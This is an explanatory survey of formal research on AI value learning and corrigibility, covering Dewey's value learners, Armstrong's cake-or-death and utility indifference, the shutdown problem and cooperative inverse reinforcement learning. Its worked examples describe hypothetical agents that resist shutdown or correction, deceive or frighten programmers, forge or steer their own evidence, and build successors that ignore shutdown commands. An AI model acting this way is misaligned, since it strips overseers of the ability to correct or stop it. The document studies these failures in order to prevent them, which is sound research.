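Perhaps we could avoid all these definitions and just tell the machine in ordinary words to fulfil our values. A machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would also be intelligent enough to know what we meant.

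A machine can know what its makers meant without being motivated to do it. This is true of the AI in the first of Yudkowsky's 2001 dialogues, which carries on with its plan to copy its programmer. A superintelligence with a faulty goal could predict exactly how its makers would complain, and even which program they should have written instead. It would have these as ordinary facts about the world, useful for anticipating what its makers will do.

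The usual reply is to make what we meant the AI's goal. In Christiano's proposal, the AI maximises U, so whatever it learns about U changes what it does. An AI that maximised something else could learn just as much about U without changing what it does. Bostrom likewise ended his moral permissibility goal with an instruction to follow its intended meaning, but this has an effect only if the machine is already built to act on what its instructions are intended to mean.

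The designers therefore have to write that motive into the first version of the program, which may be much too simple to understand the words "intended meaning". They can't leave this to the superintelligence, because the first version determines what the superintelligence will want. It is also not clear that explaining meaning in general to a machine is easier than explaining ethics. Christiano's definition at least avoids relying on the machine's grasp of English, since it replaces words such as "want" and "right" with recorded data, a search and a computer program. However, the AI may then know exactly what its goal is but be unable to tell, for a long time, what the goal requires.

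## Value learners: agents with a probability distribution over utility functions (2011 to 2014)

Extrapolated volition and Christiano's number U both define a goal that a machine can know only approximately, but the machine still has to choose its actions. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey, then at the Singularity Institute, gave a rule for doing so. He called an agent that follows this rule a value learner. The agent has a pool of possible utility functions and gives each a probability based on what it has observed. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility, weighting each function by its probability.

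Dewey began from the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a very intelligent machine improves itself repeatedly and the future comes to depend on its goals. The idea comes from a 1965 paper by I. J. Good. Dewey cites that paper but not Good's 1967 note on the value of evidence. Hibbard (2012) identifies three papers from the same 2011 conference, including Dewey's, that used the mathematics of rational agents to analyse how AI systems may fail their designers.

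### Why Dewey rejected reward

The mathematics of value learners came from AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000 and set out at length in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007). At each step AIXI acts, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every computer program that could be producing what it receives, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. It drops the programs whose predictions fail and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward under the rest, a calculation that no computer can carry out in full.

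We can write the rule for a reward maximiser as follows, in a simpler notation than Dewey's:

a* = argmaxₐ Σ_H P(H | h, a) (rₖ + … + rₘ)

Here h is the history of actions and observations so far, a is a possible next action, and H is a complete history up to the last step m. P(H | h, a) is the probability of H if the agent takes action a next. The rewards from the current step k onwards are rₖ to rₘ. The agent averages the total reward over the possible histories and picks the action with the highest average.

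As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out, AIXI starts out very uncertain about both its environment and its reward function. It therefore explores to find out what earns reward. But it is certain of its objective, which is to maximize the sum of the rewards it receives.

Suppose a woman has a robot that can plant ten garden beds in a day, and she sends it one point by remote control for each bed she likes. The robot can earn ten points by gardening well, but if it can take the remote control and send itself a thousand, then under the rule above it should do that instead. Dewey concluded that agents built on reward would "often work at cross-purposes to us". Guarding the remote control makes the points harder to steal, but the robot would still be trying to get points, not to plant beds she likes.

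Nick Hay had made much the same objection in slides for a 2005 talk at the University of Auckland. Hay (2005) argued in *Optimal Agents* that reward achieves what people want only if something in the environment, such as a person who controls the reward signal, firmly ties that signal to the things they care about. If the tie is imperfect, the result is what he called the genie problem, in which you get what you wish for. He disliked comparing reward to the upbringing of children and thought it was more like controlling a drug addict's supply, though he added that it was really like neither.

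### A utility function over histories

Hay proposed instead that the designer choose which feature of the world matters. For a thermostat, this might be the room's temperature over time. For an agent playing the Game of Life, a simulation of cells evolving on a grid, it might be the number of gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. The agent then maximises the expected utility of that feature, even if it cannot observe the feature directly.

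Dewey's second agent, which he credited to Hay, follows this approach. It has a utility function U that scores complete histories, and U takes the place of the rewards:

a* = argmaxₐ Σ_H P(H | h, a) U(H)

If the robot's utility function U counts the beds planted with vegetables, the robot has no use for the remote control. But U is fixed, so the robot will resist its owner if she wants to correct it, and the designer has to specify U correctly before switching the robot on.

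Hay saw this difficulty too. He wrote on one of his slides, "We don't know what we want well enough to write it into a program." He suggested designing agents that learn our utility function, and thought a formal version might include a second agent in the environment, whose utility function the first would have to learn and implement. He listed the problem as future work six years before Dewey's paper appeared.

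### Paying a flower bed to learn

Dewey's third agent, the value learner, has two probability distributions:

a* = argmaxₐ Σ_H P₁(H | h, a) Σ_U P₂(U | H) U(H)

P₁ predicts what will happen, as before. P₂(U | H) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given everything in the history H. The inner sum scores each history with every utility function in the pool and weights each score by that function's probability.

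Suppose the pool contains two utility functions. One counts vegetable beds and the other counts flower beds, and the robot gives the first a probability of 0.6. The owner has left a note in a distant shed saying which she wants. Fetching it takes as long as planting one bed. The robot can plant at once or fetch the note first:

| First action | Complete history | Probability of the history | Value of the history |
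|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | Ten vegetable beds, note unread | 1 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| Fetch the note | Note asks for vegetables, nine vegetable beds | 0.6 | 1 × 9 = 9 |
| Fetch the note | Note asks for flowers, nine flower beds | 0.4 | 1 × 9 = 9 |

Planting at once is worth 6, and ten beds of flowers would be worth only 4. Fetching the note is worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 9 = 9, so the robot gives up one bed to find out what the owner wants. It would still fetch the note if that meant giving up more than one bed, as long as it gave up fewer than four.

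An agent with a fixed utility function that gives 0.6 for each vegetable bed and 0.4 for each flower bed would also plant vegetables, but it would never fetch the note, because after the walk it could plant only nine beds, for a score of 5.4. The value learner goes to the shed because it scores each history with the probabilities it would have at the end of that history, which depend on the note's contents.

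The robot can't expect the note to favour vegetables, because the probabilities it might have after reading the note average out to its present 0.6, as in Ramsey's argument. The forum post *value learners and wireheading* credits Dewey with the general point that an agent cannot deliberately make one utility function more probable, as long as its probabilities are well behaved. If P₂ treated any note as proof, no matter who wrote it, the robot could write its own. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studied value learners that manipulate their evidence in this way.

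### Who decides what counts as evidence

The inner sum in Dewey's third formula gives one number for each complete history. We can call it Ū(H):

Ū(H) = Σ_U P₂(U | H) U(H)

Replacing U with Ū in the second formula gives exactly the same behaviour. In the garden, Ū assigns 6 to ten vegetable beds if the note is unread. After a note asking for vegetables, it assigns 9 to nine vegetable beds and 0 to nine flower beds. We can therefore describe a value learner as an agent with a fixed objective. It can revise its estimate of whether its owner wants vegetables, but it cannot come to doubt the rule it uses to infer its owner's wishes from its observations.

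Suppose the designer forgot that notes carry information about what people want, so the probability of vegetables stays at 0.6 whatever the note says. The trip to the shed is now worth 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, so the robot stays in the garden. If the owner then offers to correct P₂, which would also take as long as planting one bed, the robot judges the offer by its present P₂. If it accepted, it would plant at most nine beds, scoring 5.4 if they are vegetables and 3.6 if they are flowers. It therefore has a reason to refuse, as Omohundro's chess robot would refuse to take up checkers.

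Hay's slides help explain why the robot can't learn P₂ by trial and error. An agent can test its predictions at every step by comparing them with the next observation. But it usually can't test its inference from a complete history to what the designer cares about, because it can't observe that directly. Reinforcement learning is the exception because the agent observes the reward, but an agent that learns values has no such observation to check against.

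Dewey states in his abstract that a value learner can learn any utility function, provided that its designers tell it what counts as evidence for one. He did not specify that rule, P₂. Ramachandran and Amir had written down part of such a rule in 2007, a formula for how likely a person is to choose each action given what she values. Dewey's eight references include Hay, Hutter, Omohundro and a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, but neither *Creating Friendly AI* nor any of the research on learning preferences from behaviour.

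### Values in a sealed envelope

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explained value learning with an example. Suppose we write down a set of values, seal it in an envelope, and give an AI of human-level intelligence the final goal of realising those values. The AI cannot read the contents at first, but it can form hypotheses about them and assign each a probability based on what it knows about people and what they write. For example, it could judge that a wish to reduce needless suffering is more likely to be in the envelope than a wish to cover the lakes with plastic bags.

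According to *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group summary, the AI would act on its best understanding of its implicit goals and be motivated to learn more about them. Only its beliefs about what is in the envelope change, while its goal of realising the contents stays fixed, like the value learner's Ū.

Bostrom also gave a formal version, which differs from Dewey's in what it scores:

a* = argmaxₐ Σ_w P(w | E, a) Σ_U P(V(U) | w) U(w)

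E is the evidence the AI has, and w is a possible world, including the facts the AI never observes. V is a criterion for the right values, such as "the values described in the envelope", and V(U) is the statement that the utility function U meets it. The AI assigns a probability to each world and, for each world, a probability to each utility function being the correct one there.

This changes what the gardening robot can achieve by forging a note. Under a careless P₂, a forged note counts as evidence because it is part of the history. In Bostrom's version, the robot considers worlds in which it has forged a note, and the owner still wants vegetables in only 60% of them. Forging a note that asks for vegetables and then planting nine beds is therefore worth 5.4, less than the 6 the robot gets by planting straight away. This protection works only if V refers to what the owner wants rather than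 to what the note says.

V is also where a definition such as extrapolated volition would go. The designer still has to supply that definition and the probabilities P(V(U) | w). For the garden, the designer would have to say which facts about a world, perhaps about the owner's brain or her past behaviour, make it true that she wants vegetables.

### Utility computed from a model of the world

Bill Hibbard, the critic of *Creating Friendly AI* mentioned earlier, came at the problem from the agent's observations. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace what it observes with anything it likes. They argued that an agent that scores its observations will use the box, since false observations can score as highly as it wishes. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed two steps instead. The agent first infers a model q of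 its environment from its history h, and then computes utility from what the model implies about the state of the environment:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z),

where z is a possible history of the model's internal states.

In one of his examples, the agent can observe a variable that is either true or false. The variable keeps its value for four steps and is then reset at random. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value. By observing the variable, it can predict correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. The agent can also overwrite its own observations. If its score depended on matching them, it could make them agree with every prediction and average 1. But its score depends on the variable in its model, and without real observations it could only guess that variable's value and would average 0.5, so it leaves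 its observations alone.

The designer can't write such a utility function in terms of a model the agent hasn't learned yet. Hibbard proposed writing a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", with pictures and descriptions that the agent later matches to something in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. He used two examples to show that the approach can work, but acknowledged that they didn't prove it for a broad class of agents. He also noted that in a fully predictable environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model has no reason to keep observing it.

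Hibbard's agent is uncertain about the state of the world, whereas Dewey's is also uncertain about which utility function is right. Hibbard proved that, under some usual assumptions, his agent will not choose to modify its utility function. This suited his purpose because the agent won't rewrite itself to enjoy delusions. But if its owner finds that her specification matched the wrong John Smith, the agent won't choose to correct its utility function either.

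His later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), describes a two-stage design. The first agent only learns a model of the environment and has no utility function in the ordinary sense. The second agent then acts, using its own utility function. Separating the stages postpones the choice of actions until the model is good, but the designer still has to specify how to turn a model of people into a score for what they value.

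### The value learning problem

*The Value Learning Problem*, a 2014 report by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a superintelligent machine will do what it is programmed to do, but that its program may fit its programmers' intentions poorly. Soares's opening example is a machine told to cure cancer by finding a process that removes cancerous cells from the body. That instruction doesn't forbid taking other people's laboratories or experimenting on people without their consent.

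Soares divided the missing part of Dewey's formula into research questions but did not write a new one. Some questions were about learning values from labelled examples, and others were about systems that model their operators' preferences and act on them.

Labelled examples can be as ambiguous as the traveller's past taxi rides. Suppose the owner labels photographs of gardens as good or bad, and every good one has both vegetables and a fence, while the bad ones have neither. The labels don't show which of the two she wants, but her label for a fenced garden without vegetables would settle it. The robot would have to notice that the two explanations predict different labels for such a garden, and ask about it despite never having seen one. It can do that only if both explanations are already in its pool.

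Modelling the operator requires no labels, but the machine then needs an account of how her preferences lead to what she says and does, including her mistakes. This account is another form of P₂, one that psychologists and economists could at least help to write.

### Utility functions for AIXI today

Formal work on AIXI has continued mainly with utility functions that somebody supplies. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replaced AIXI's reward with any continuous utility function over histories, meaning roughly one for which events in the distant future make little difference. They proved that a best policy then exists, whereas without continuity it may not. For example, suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. The agent should press eventually, but it always does better by waiting one more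 step.

They are partly motivated by safety. They think AIXI would probably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards the creators chose, and that users may want to specify the utility function themselves. Their agent doesn't learn what its utility function should be. But a value learner's Ū is also a function of histories and depends only on the steps up to m, so their result should extend to Dewey's agent if we also give values to histories that break off early. They do not cite Dewey or make this connection.

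London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, proved a value-of-information theorem for an agent that refines its own values. That makes the agent more like Kreps's diner than Dewey's robot.

### Nothing about the switch

None of these papers proves anything about whether the agent would let people turn it off. Wyeth and Hutter come closest, because their mathematics allows an interaction to end early, which one can interpret as the agent's death. In one example, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action is equally likely to give a reward of 2 or to end the interaction without one. With each step counting half as much as the one before, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth ⅔. The agent avoids the ending because it can get no more reward afterward. No person decides when the interaction ends, so the agent can't learn anything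 from such a decision.

A value learner could also have a reason to resist being switched off. Suppose the robot has planted three beds when its owner comes out of the house and reaches for the switch. Both utility functions in its pool count beds, so stopping at three is never better than planting more. However unsure the robot is about whether she wants vegetables or flowers, it has a reason to keep her away from the switch. It would have a reason to let her use the switch only if its pool included a utility function on which further planting does harm, perhaps because she wants to keep the lawn, and if her reaching for the switch counted as evidence for that function under P₂. Dewey's formula allows a designer to include both, but doesn't require it.

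## Learners with a motive to steer or block their own learning (2010 to 2015)

The gardening robot fetched its owner's note because it expected to do better once it knew what she wanted. A value learner can also expect such knowledge to make it do worse, which gives it a reason to avoid learning. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, described how this happens in *Cake, or death!*, a 2012 forum post.

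### Cake or death

An agent is unsure whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people, and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. If baking is right, each cake is worth 1 and deaths are worth nothing. If killing is right, each death is worth 1 and cakes are worth nothing. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before choosing, it can ask its programmer which is right, with no penalty for asking, and it will accept whatever he answers.

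If the agent doesn't ask, a cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it kills three people. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking a cake or killing three people. Whether it asks depends on whether it scores these outcomes by its current values or by the values it will have after the answer. The outcomes are worth 0.5 and 1.5 by its current values, an average of 1, which is less than the 1.5 it gets without asking, so it doesn't ask. They are worth 1 and 3 by its later values, an average of 2, so it asks.

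An agent that judges possible futures by its present values makes the same calculation as Omohundro's chess robot, which judged a future of playing checkers by a function that counted only chess. Dewey's and Bostrom's formulas avoid this because they score each possible future with the probabilities that hold in that future. But Dewey pointed out in *Value loading* that such formulas are still open to a more advanced version of the problem.

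In that version, the agent has worked out that the programmer would say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its probabilities stay at 0.5 and killing three people has an expected value of 1.5. So it kills three people without asking, although it knows what the answer would be. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would give up as much as 1.5 to hear the programmer say "cake".

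An agent that can choose whom to ask can also control the answer it gets. *Cake or Death toy model for corrigibility*, a 2016 post, describes 100 people called Harry, who always say "cake", and one called Gertrude, who always says "death". With the original payoffs, asking a Harry is worth 1 to the agent, asking nobody is worth 1.5, and asking Gertrude is worth 3, so the agent seeks out Gertrude.

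The theorem that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility does not apply here, because it assumes that observing something does not alter the situation, and the programmer's answer does alter it. Under the agent's rule, killing becomes wrong only when the programmer says so. A comment on *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, a 2014 follow-up post, describes a child who knows that his mother would forbid him a cookie but thinks it is fine to take one until she does.

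The motive disappears if no action of the agent can change the expected outcome of its own learning. Let C(u) be the statement that u is the correct utility function. Then for every u and every action a,

E[ P(C(u)) | a ] = P(C(u)).

The condition requires the agent's possible future probabilities to average out to its present one, whatever it does. The agent can still learn. For example, a question may move the probability of cake from 0.5 to 0 or 1, as long as the agent thinks both answers equally likely. Asking Gertrude breaks the condition because it is certain to move the probability of death to 1. If the agent knows that its programmer would say "cake", the condition requires it to value cake already, so it bakes a cake whether it asks or not.

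### Motivated value selection

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, treated these cases as examples of a general conflict. An agent that learns its values while it operates is already acting on the values it has, so it has both a motive and many chances to influence what it learns. It could question people when they are tired, or ask leading questions. In extreme cases it could threaten people, or take over the channel that carries their answers and answer its own questions.

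He named the condition above "conservation of expected ethics", after the corresponding property of ordinary beliefs. A Bayesian agent can't expect evidence to move its belief about a fact in a particular direction. Its values don't automatically have this property, because the designer chooses the rule that links the agent's observations to what it counts as right.

The condition turned out to be too weak. Suppose the agent thinks cakes and deaths are equally likely to be the right thing to make. It can make three of the easy one but only one of the hard one, and it will learn which is which before it acts. It will then make three of the easy one, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Now suppose someone it trusts is about to say that the right option is the hard one. After hearing this, it would make one of the hard option, worth 1, so it would rather not hear it. But because it doesn't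 yet know which option is hard, its probability that cakes are right stays at 0.5 whether or not it hears this, which satisfies the condition.

Armstrong therefore required the same equality given any fact h:

E[ P(C(u) | h, a) ] = P(C(u) | h).

If h is "cakes are easy", an agent that has heard the remark would give cake a probability of 0 given h. The condition requires the agent to do the same even if it avoids the remark, so it gains nothing by avoiding it. Armstrong admitted that he did not know how to build such an agent, and that the condition might be too strong to be useful.

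*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a neater example of the same weakness. An agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide whether it plays white or black. It earns a point if its own side wins, but before the toss it can reverse the reward and earn the point if its opponent wins. The chance that a white victory will earn the point is 50% either way, so the average condition holds. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward and deliberately loses. For any given result of the toss, however, the reversal changes which colour has to win for the agent to earn the point, and the stronger condition forbids this.

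A learning process is called uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on the environment, so that learning about the reward is learning a fact. Commenters on a 2014 post, *Proper value learning through indifference*, asked why anyone would design a value learner differently. They argued that an agent that values cookies only if its creator wants it to have them can't change what the creator wants by not asking. The reply was that what the creator wants is hard to specify. If the rule is that something is bad when a human says so, the AI can prevent it from ever becoming bad by killing all the humans. The rule could instead refer to what people would say freely, but then somebody has to define "freely". One participant added that in a young AI it is far easier to refer to an input field that the programmers fill in than to their real intentions, and an AI can tamper with an input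 field.

Which side is right depends on whether the agent's objective is external. If the objective is whatever people tell the agent, it has a motive to steer or block its own learning, which is the cake or death problem. That motive disappears if the objective is what people want, but the designer then has to find a way to refer to what they want.

### Utility indifference

In an earlier paper, *Utility indifference* (2010), Armstrong imagined an AI wired with explosives and a guard with a finger on the detonator. An AI that understands the arrangement will take control of the detonator before it misbehaves. Armstrong's solution, which did not require the AI to be uncertain about anything, was to adjust its utility function so that being blown up counts as no worse than carrying on.

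Suppose the detonator's signal passes through a random device that almost always lets it through but has a tiny chance of blocking it. For any history up to that moment, let E₁ be the worlds in which the signal gets through and E₀ the worlds in which the device blocks it. U(E) is the average of the AI's original utility u over the worlds in E. The new utility function v is the same as u, except that in the worlds where the signal gets through

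v(w) = u(w) − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

The subtraction takes away what the AI would expect to get if the signal worked, and the addition gives it what it would expect if the signal failed.

The chess robot expected 900 games if it did nothing and 1,000 if it could remove the 10% risk that its roboticist would shut it down. Suppose it can remove that risk by cutting the wire, but loses one game by doing so. Under its original function it would still cut the wire, because 999 games is better than 900. With the compensating term, a world in which he shuts it down is worth 0 − 0 + 1,000 = 1,000, the same as one in which he doesn't. Doing nothing is then worth 1,000 and cutting the wire 999, so the robot leaves the wire alone. It also has no reason to make him press the button.

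The designers need access to u for this, but don't have to understand it. In the discussion of *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a 2010 post on the same idea, a participant pointed out that the AI would behave exactly as if it were certain that the signal would fail. Armstrong agreed, but preferred to change the AI's values, because a superintelligence with a false belief might act unpredictably. The participant also doubted that the explosives would help much. An AI that ignores them still has a reason to look cooperative, since the guard may have other ways to stop it.

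In *Proper value learning through indifference*, Armstrong extended the method from shutdown to changes of values. Someone gives £10 a day to one charity and values donations to a second charity a tenth as much. If we want her to switch, we can give £9 a day to the first charity ourselves, and by her own values she loses nothing. An AI can receive its compensation directly in utility. In the notation of the 2015 paper, an agent that has been maximising u, plus a constant C from earlier changes, goes over to a new function v by maximising

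v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u) + C,

where u→v means that the change goes through and u→u that a random device blocks it.

Suppose the chess robot's owner changes its goal to checkers, and it can win 300 games of checkers. After the change it expects 300 − 300 + 1,000 = 1,000, the same as before, so it has no reason to prevent or hasten the change. If preparing in advance let it win 400 games of checkers, it would expect 400 − 400 + 1,000, the same total, so it doesn't prepare. It would even burn the checkerboards to win one more game of chess. Armstrong proved that such an agent maximises its original goal u until the change and its new goal v afterwards, and he accepted the burnt checkerboards as a consequence of indifference.

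Some readers of the 2014 post doubted that this was learning. One wrote that the AI just holds still while people force-feed it values, and worried about saboteurs. Armstrong answered that the agent would resist any change that didn't come through the approved process. He conceded that an ideal learner who knew what it would value tomorrow would value it today, and that his agent met only the weaker condition of being indifferent to the change.

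### The shutdown problem

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong examined how much indifference can achieve. They called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction, despite the usual incentives to resist. A corrigible agent at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or report the breakage, and keeps itself correctable as it builds new systems.

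To make this precise they studied a simple case, the shutdown problem. The programmers have a utility function U_N for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a function U that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the shutdown button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
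3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The obvious approach is to give the agent a fixed reward for shutting down. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and there is an even chance that the programmers will press the button. With a shutdown reward of 2, an honest agent expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If it can prevent the button from being pressed through a deception that reduces its reward by 1, it gets 9. With a shutdown reward of 20, an honest agent expects 15, but it can get 20 by frightening the programmers into pressing the button. A reward of exactly 10 removes both motives, but only until the agent's expected reward from normal operation changes.

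So the authors used a version of Armstrong's compensation that depends on the agent's first action a. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets U_N. If somebody does, it gets U_S + f(a), where

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

They proved that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't give up anything to make a press more or less likely. Until the button is pressed, it behaves like an agent that maximises U_N and believes that nobody will press the button. The design meets the first and fifth requirements, and seems to meet the second and third.

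It fails the fourth requirement. Suppose the agent is writing software for the machines on a building site. Software that halts the machines on command would reduce the value of the project from 100 to 99. Without it, the machines would keep running after a shutdown, which is worth −1,000,000 under U_S instead of 0. If someone presses the button, the agent gets 0 − 0 + 99 = 99 with the safe software and −1,000,000 + 1,000,000 + 100 = 100 with the unsafe software. The compensation offsets the loss, so the agent writes the unsafe software. Soares and colleagues think that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but makes the agent take bad gambles. In his paper of the same year, Armstrong lists the failure among the problems his approach still has to solve.

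The second and third requirements fail in a less obvious way. Suppose the agent will get 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button then means the coin landed heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] is now 10. The agent receives the same 10 as compensation after tails, so it builds the arm. It would also dismantle any device that pressed the button after heads. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit itself to doing damage after any bad news, so that people would press it.

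A participant in the 2010 discussion had raised almost the same objection, with a plan to buy a lottery ticket and die if it lost. Armstrong replied that his formula compares only worlds with the same history up to the random event, and in all of those the ticket has already lost. The same reasoning applies to the arm. After tails, the agent would get 0 if the device blocked the signal, so its compensation is 0 and the arm gains it nothing. Soares and colleagues thought this problem might be fixable, but they considered the one about new systems harder because the compensation causes it.

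It is also unclear how much effort an agent should put into keeping other systems under control. If this comes before everything else, the agent might use all its resources checking and rechecking that it can still shut down. Later work has mostly narrowed the problem or added assumptions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference secures shutdown, but mainly by assuming that people stay vigilant and can still shut down the agent and anything it has built. This is close to assuming the fourth requirement. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) claims to satisfy the other four requirements, with an extension for the fourth. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the third, because we may want an agent to ask for shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

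### What the 2015 paper says about uncertainty

Soares and colleagues listed uncertainty about the utility function among several simple proposals that are "easily seen to be unsatisfactory". They accepted that an agent with this uncertainty might appear to change its preferences as it interacts with its environment. But they held that it would still resist if its programmers tried to correct what they saw as mistakes in its rule for working out the right behaviour from the environment.

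"Corrigibility" (2015) gives an example it calls overly simplistic, in which programmers tell an agent to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans and let it learn what that involves. They expect that if it does something alarming, they can tell it they are dissatisfied. The agent has an incentive to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist if the programmers tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. The paper's preliminary judgement was that penalties for bad behaviour and uncertainty about utility functions were both "unlikely to lead to a general understanding of corrigibility".

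The paper argues this from an example and does not prove anything about uncertain agents. The agent in the example is unsure how to satisfy people but certain that satisfaction is the goal, so it does not treat a protest as evidence about whether the goal is right. The more general objection doesn't depend on the example. Dewey's value learner had a fixed rule for interpreting evidence, and refused to let its owner correct that rule. The paper favoured a system that "somehow understands that it may be flawed", but said that nobody was close to formalising one.

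A year later, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cited the paper for its method of making agents indifferent, and wrote that the key difference in their own model was that the robot knows its estimate of utility may be wrong. This difference affects whether a robot has a reason to keep its off switch working. Armstrong noted that an indifferent AI has no motive to protect its off button, and may take the button apart if it needs the materials. The taxi robot, by contrast, expected to gain 2.0 from letting the traveller cancel its booking, so it would give up anything less than 2.0 to repair her cancel button if it broke.

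## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the off-switch game (2014 to 2017)

Stuart Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley looked for a reason for a machine to keep its shutdown button working, whereas Armstrong and Soares had tried to make the machine indifferent to the button. Russell came to the question from mainstream AI research. He had raised the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour in 1998 and had co-written one of the field's best-known textbooks.

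### Russell's proposal

In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on Edge.org, Russell (2014) argued that the danger lies in machines that are very good at pursuing a utility function that does not quite match human values. He wanted the field to aim for intelligence "provably aligned with human values" instead of intelligence alone. FHI, the Oxford institute where Armstrong worked, presented the comment as describing its own position.

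Russell's slides for the talk *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, from 2014 or later, suggest making the machine uncertain, which the comment did not. They list a "broad Bayesian prior for human payoff", meaning that the machine would start by giving some probability to many different things that people might want. If it were also averse to risk, it would explore cautiously, and Russell expected it to consult people at length before doing anything serious. But a machine that hedges between objectives will not necessarily be open to correction.

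In the slides for *AI: The Story So Far*, a talk in a series hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Russell proposed that a robot's only objective should be to realise human values, that it should be uncertain at first what those values are, and that human behaviour is the best source of information about them. He argued that people will switch such a robot off only if that leads to better outcomes by their true objective, so it is in the robot's interest to let them. The argument assumes that people never press the switch by mistake.

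### Two players and one reward

Four researchers formalized the idea in two papers. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) began with two faults in the obvious plan of having a robot infer someone's reward function and then adopt it.

A robot that watches its owner in the morning may infer that she wants coffee, but it should not try to get coffee for itself. An easy fix is to give the robot the permanent objective of maximising *her* reward, whatever that turns out to be.

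The other fault, which is harder to fix, is that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts as though nobody were learning from her. Somebody who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches a robot poorly. She would do better to explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is, and let it try, even if the first cups are undrinkable.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, therefore treats the two as players in a game. A CIRL game consists of:

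- a set of states of the world, and a set of actions for each player;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), which say how likely each next state is after the human's action aᴴ and the robot's action aᴿ;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ);
- a starting distribution over states and parameters, and a discount factor.

The game starts with a randomly chosen state and parameter θ. The human sees θ and the robot does not, although both know the probabilities. At every step, both players see the state, act, see each other's actions and receive the same reward R. The robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by teaching it, so the designer does not have to program either behaviour as a goal.

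"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" shows how this changes behaviour with an example about office supplies. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. She goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. If she acts as though she were alone, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot can infer only that she prefers staples, so it makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1.00. The robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own production and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. An observer who assumed she was only maximising her immediate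 reward would conclude that θ was exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that learns to navigate a grid by watching a demonstration. Using 500 random reward functions, they compared two kinds of demonstration. The expert one went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, while the other was chosen to be instructive and visited several rewarding places. The robot did better on every measure after the instructive demonstration. It also learned best when it expected the demonstrator to be somewhat imperfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from the demonstration, and one that expects perfect behaviour finds many reward functions that would explain the same path.

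To find the best pair of strategies in a cooperative game with hidden information, each player would in general have to reason about everything the other may have seen. In CIRL only θ is hidden. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proved that the game reduces to a POMDP, the single-agent problem that Boutilier had used for preference elicitation, and that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its probabilities for θ. But each action in this POMDP includes a rule that tells the human what to do for every possible θ. With three human actions and ten values of θ, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such rules. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant. Their method also works when the human is not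 perfectly rational.

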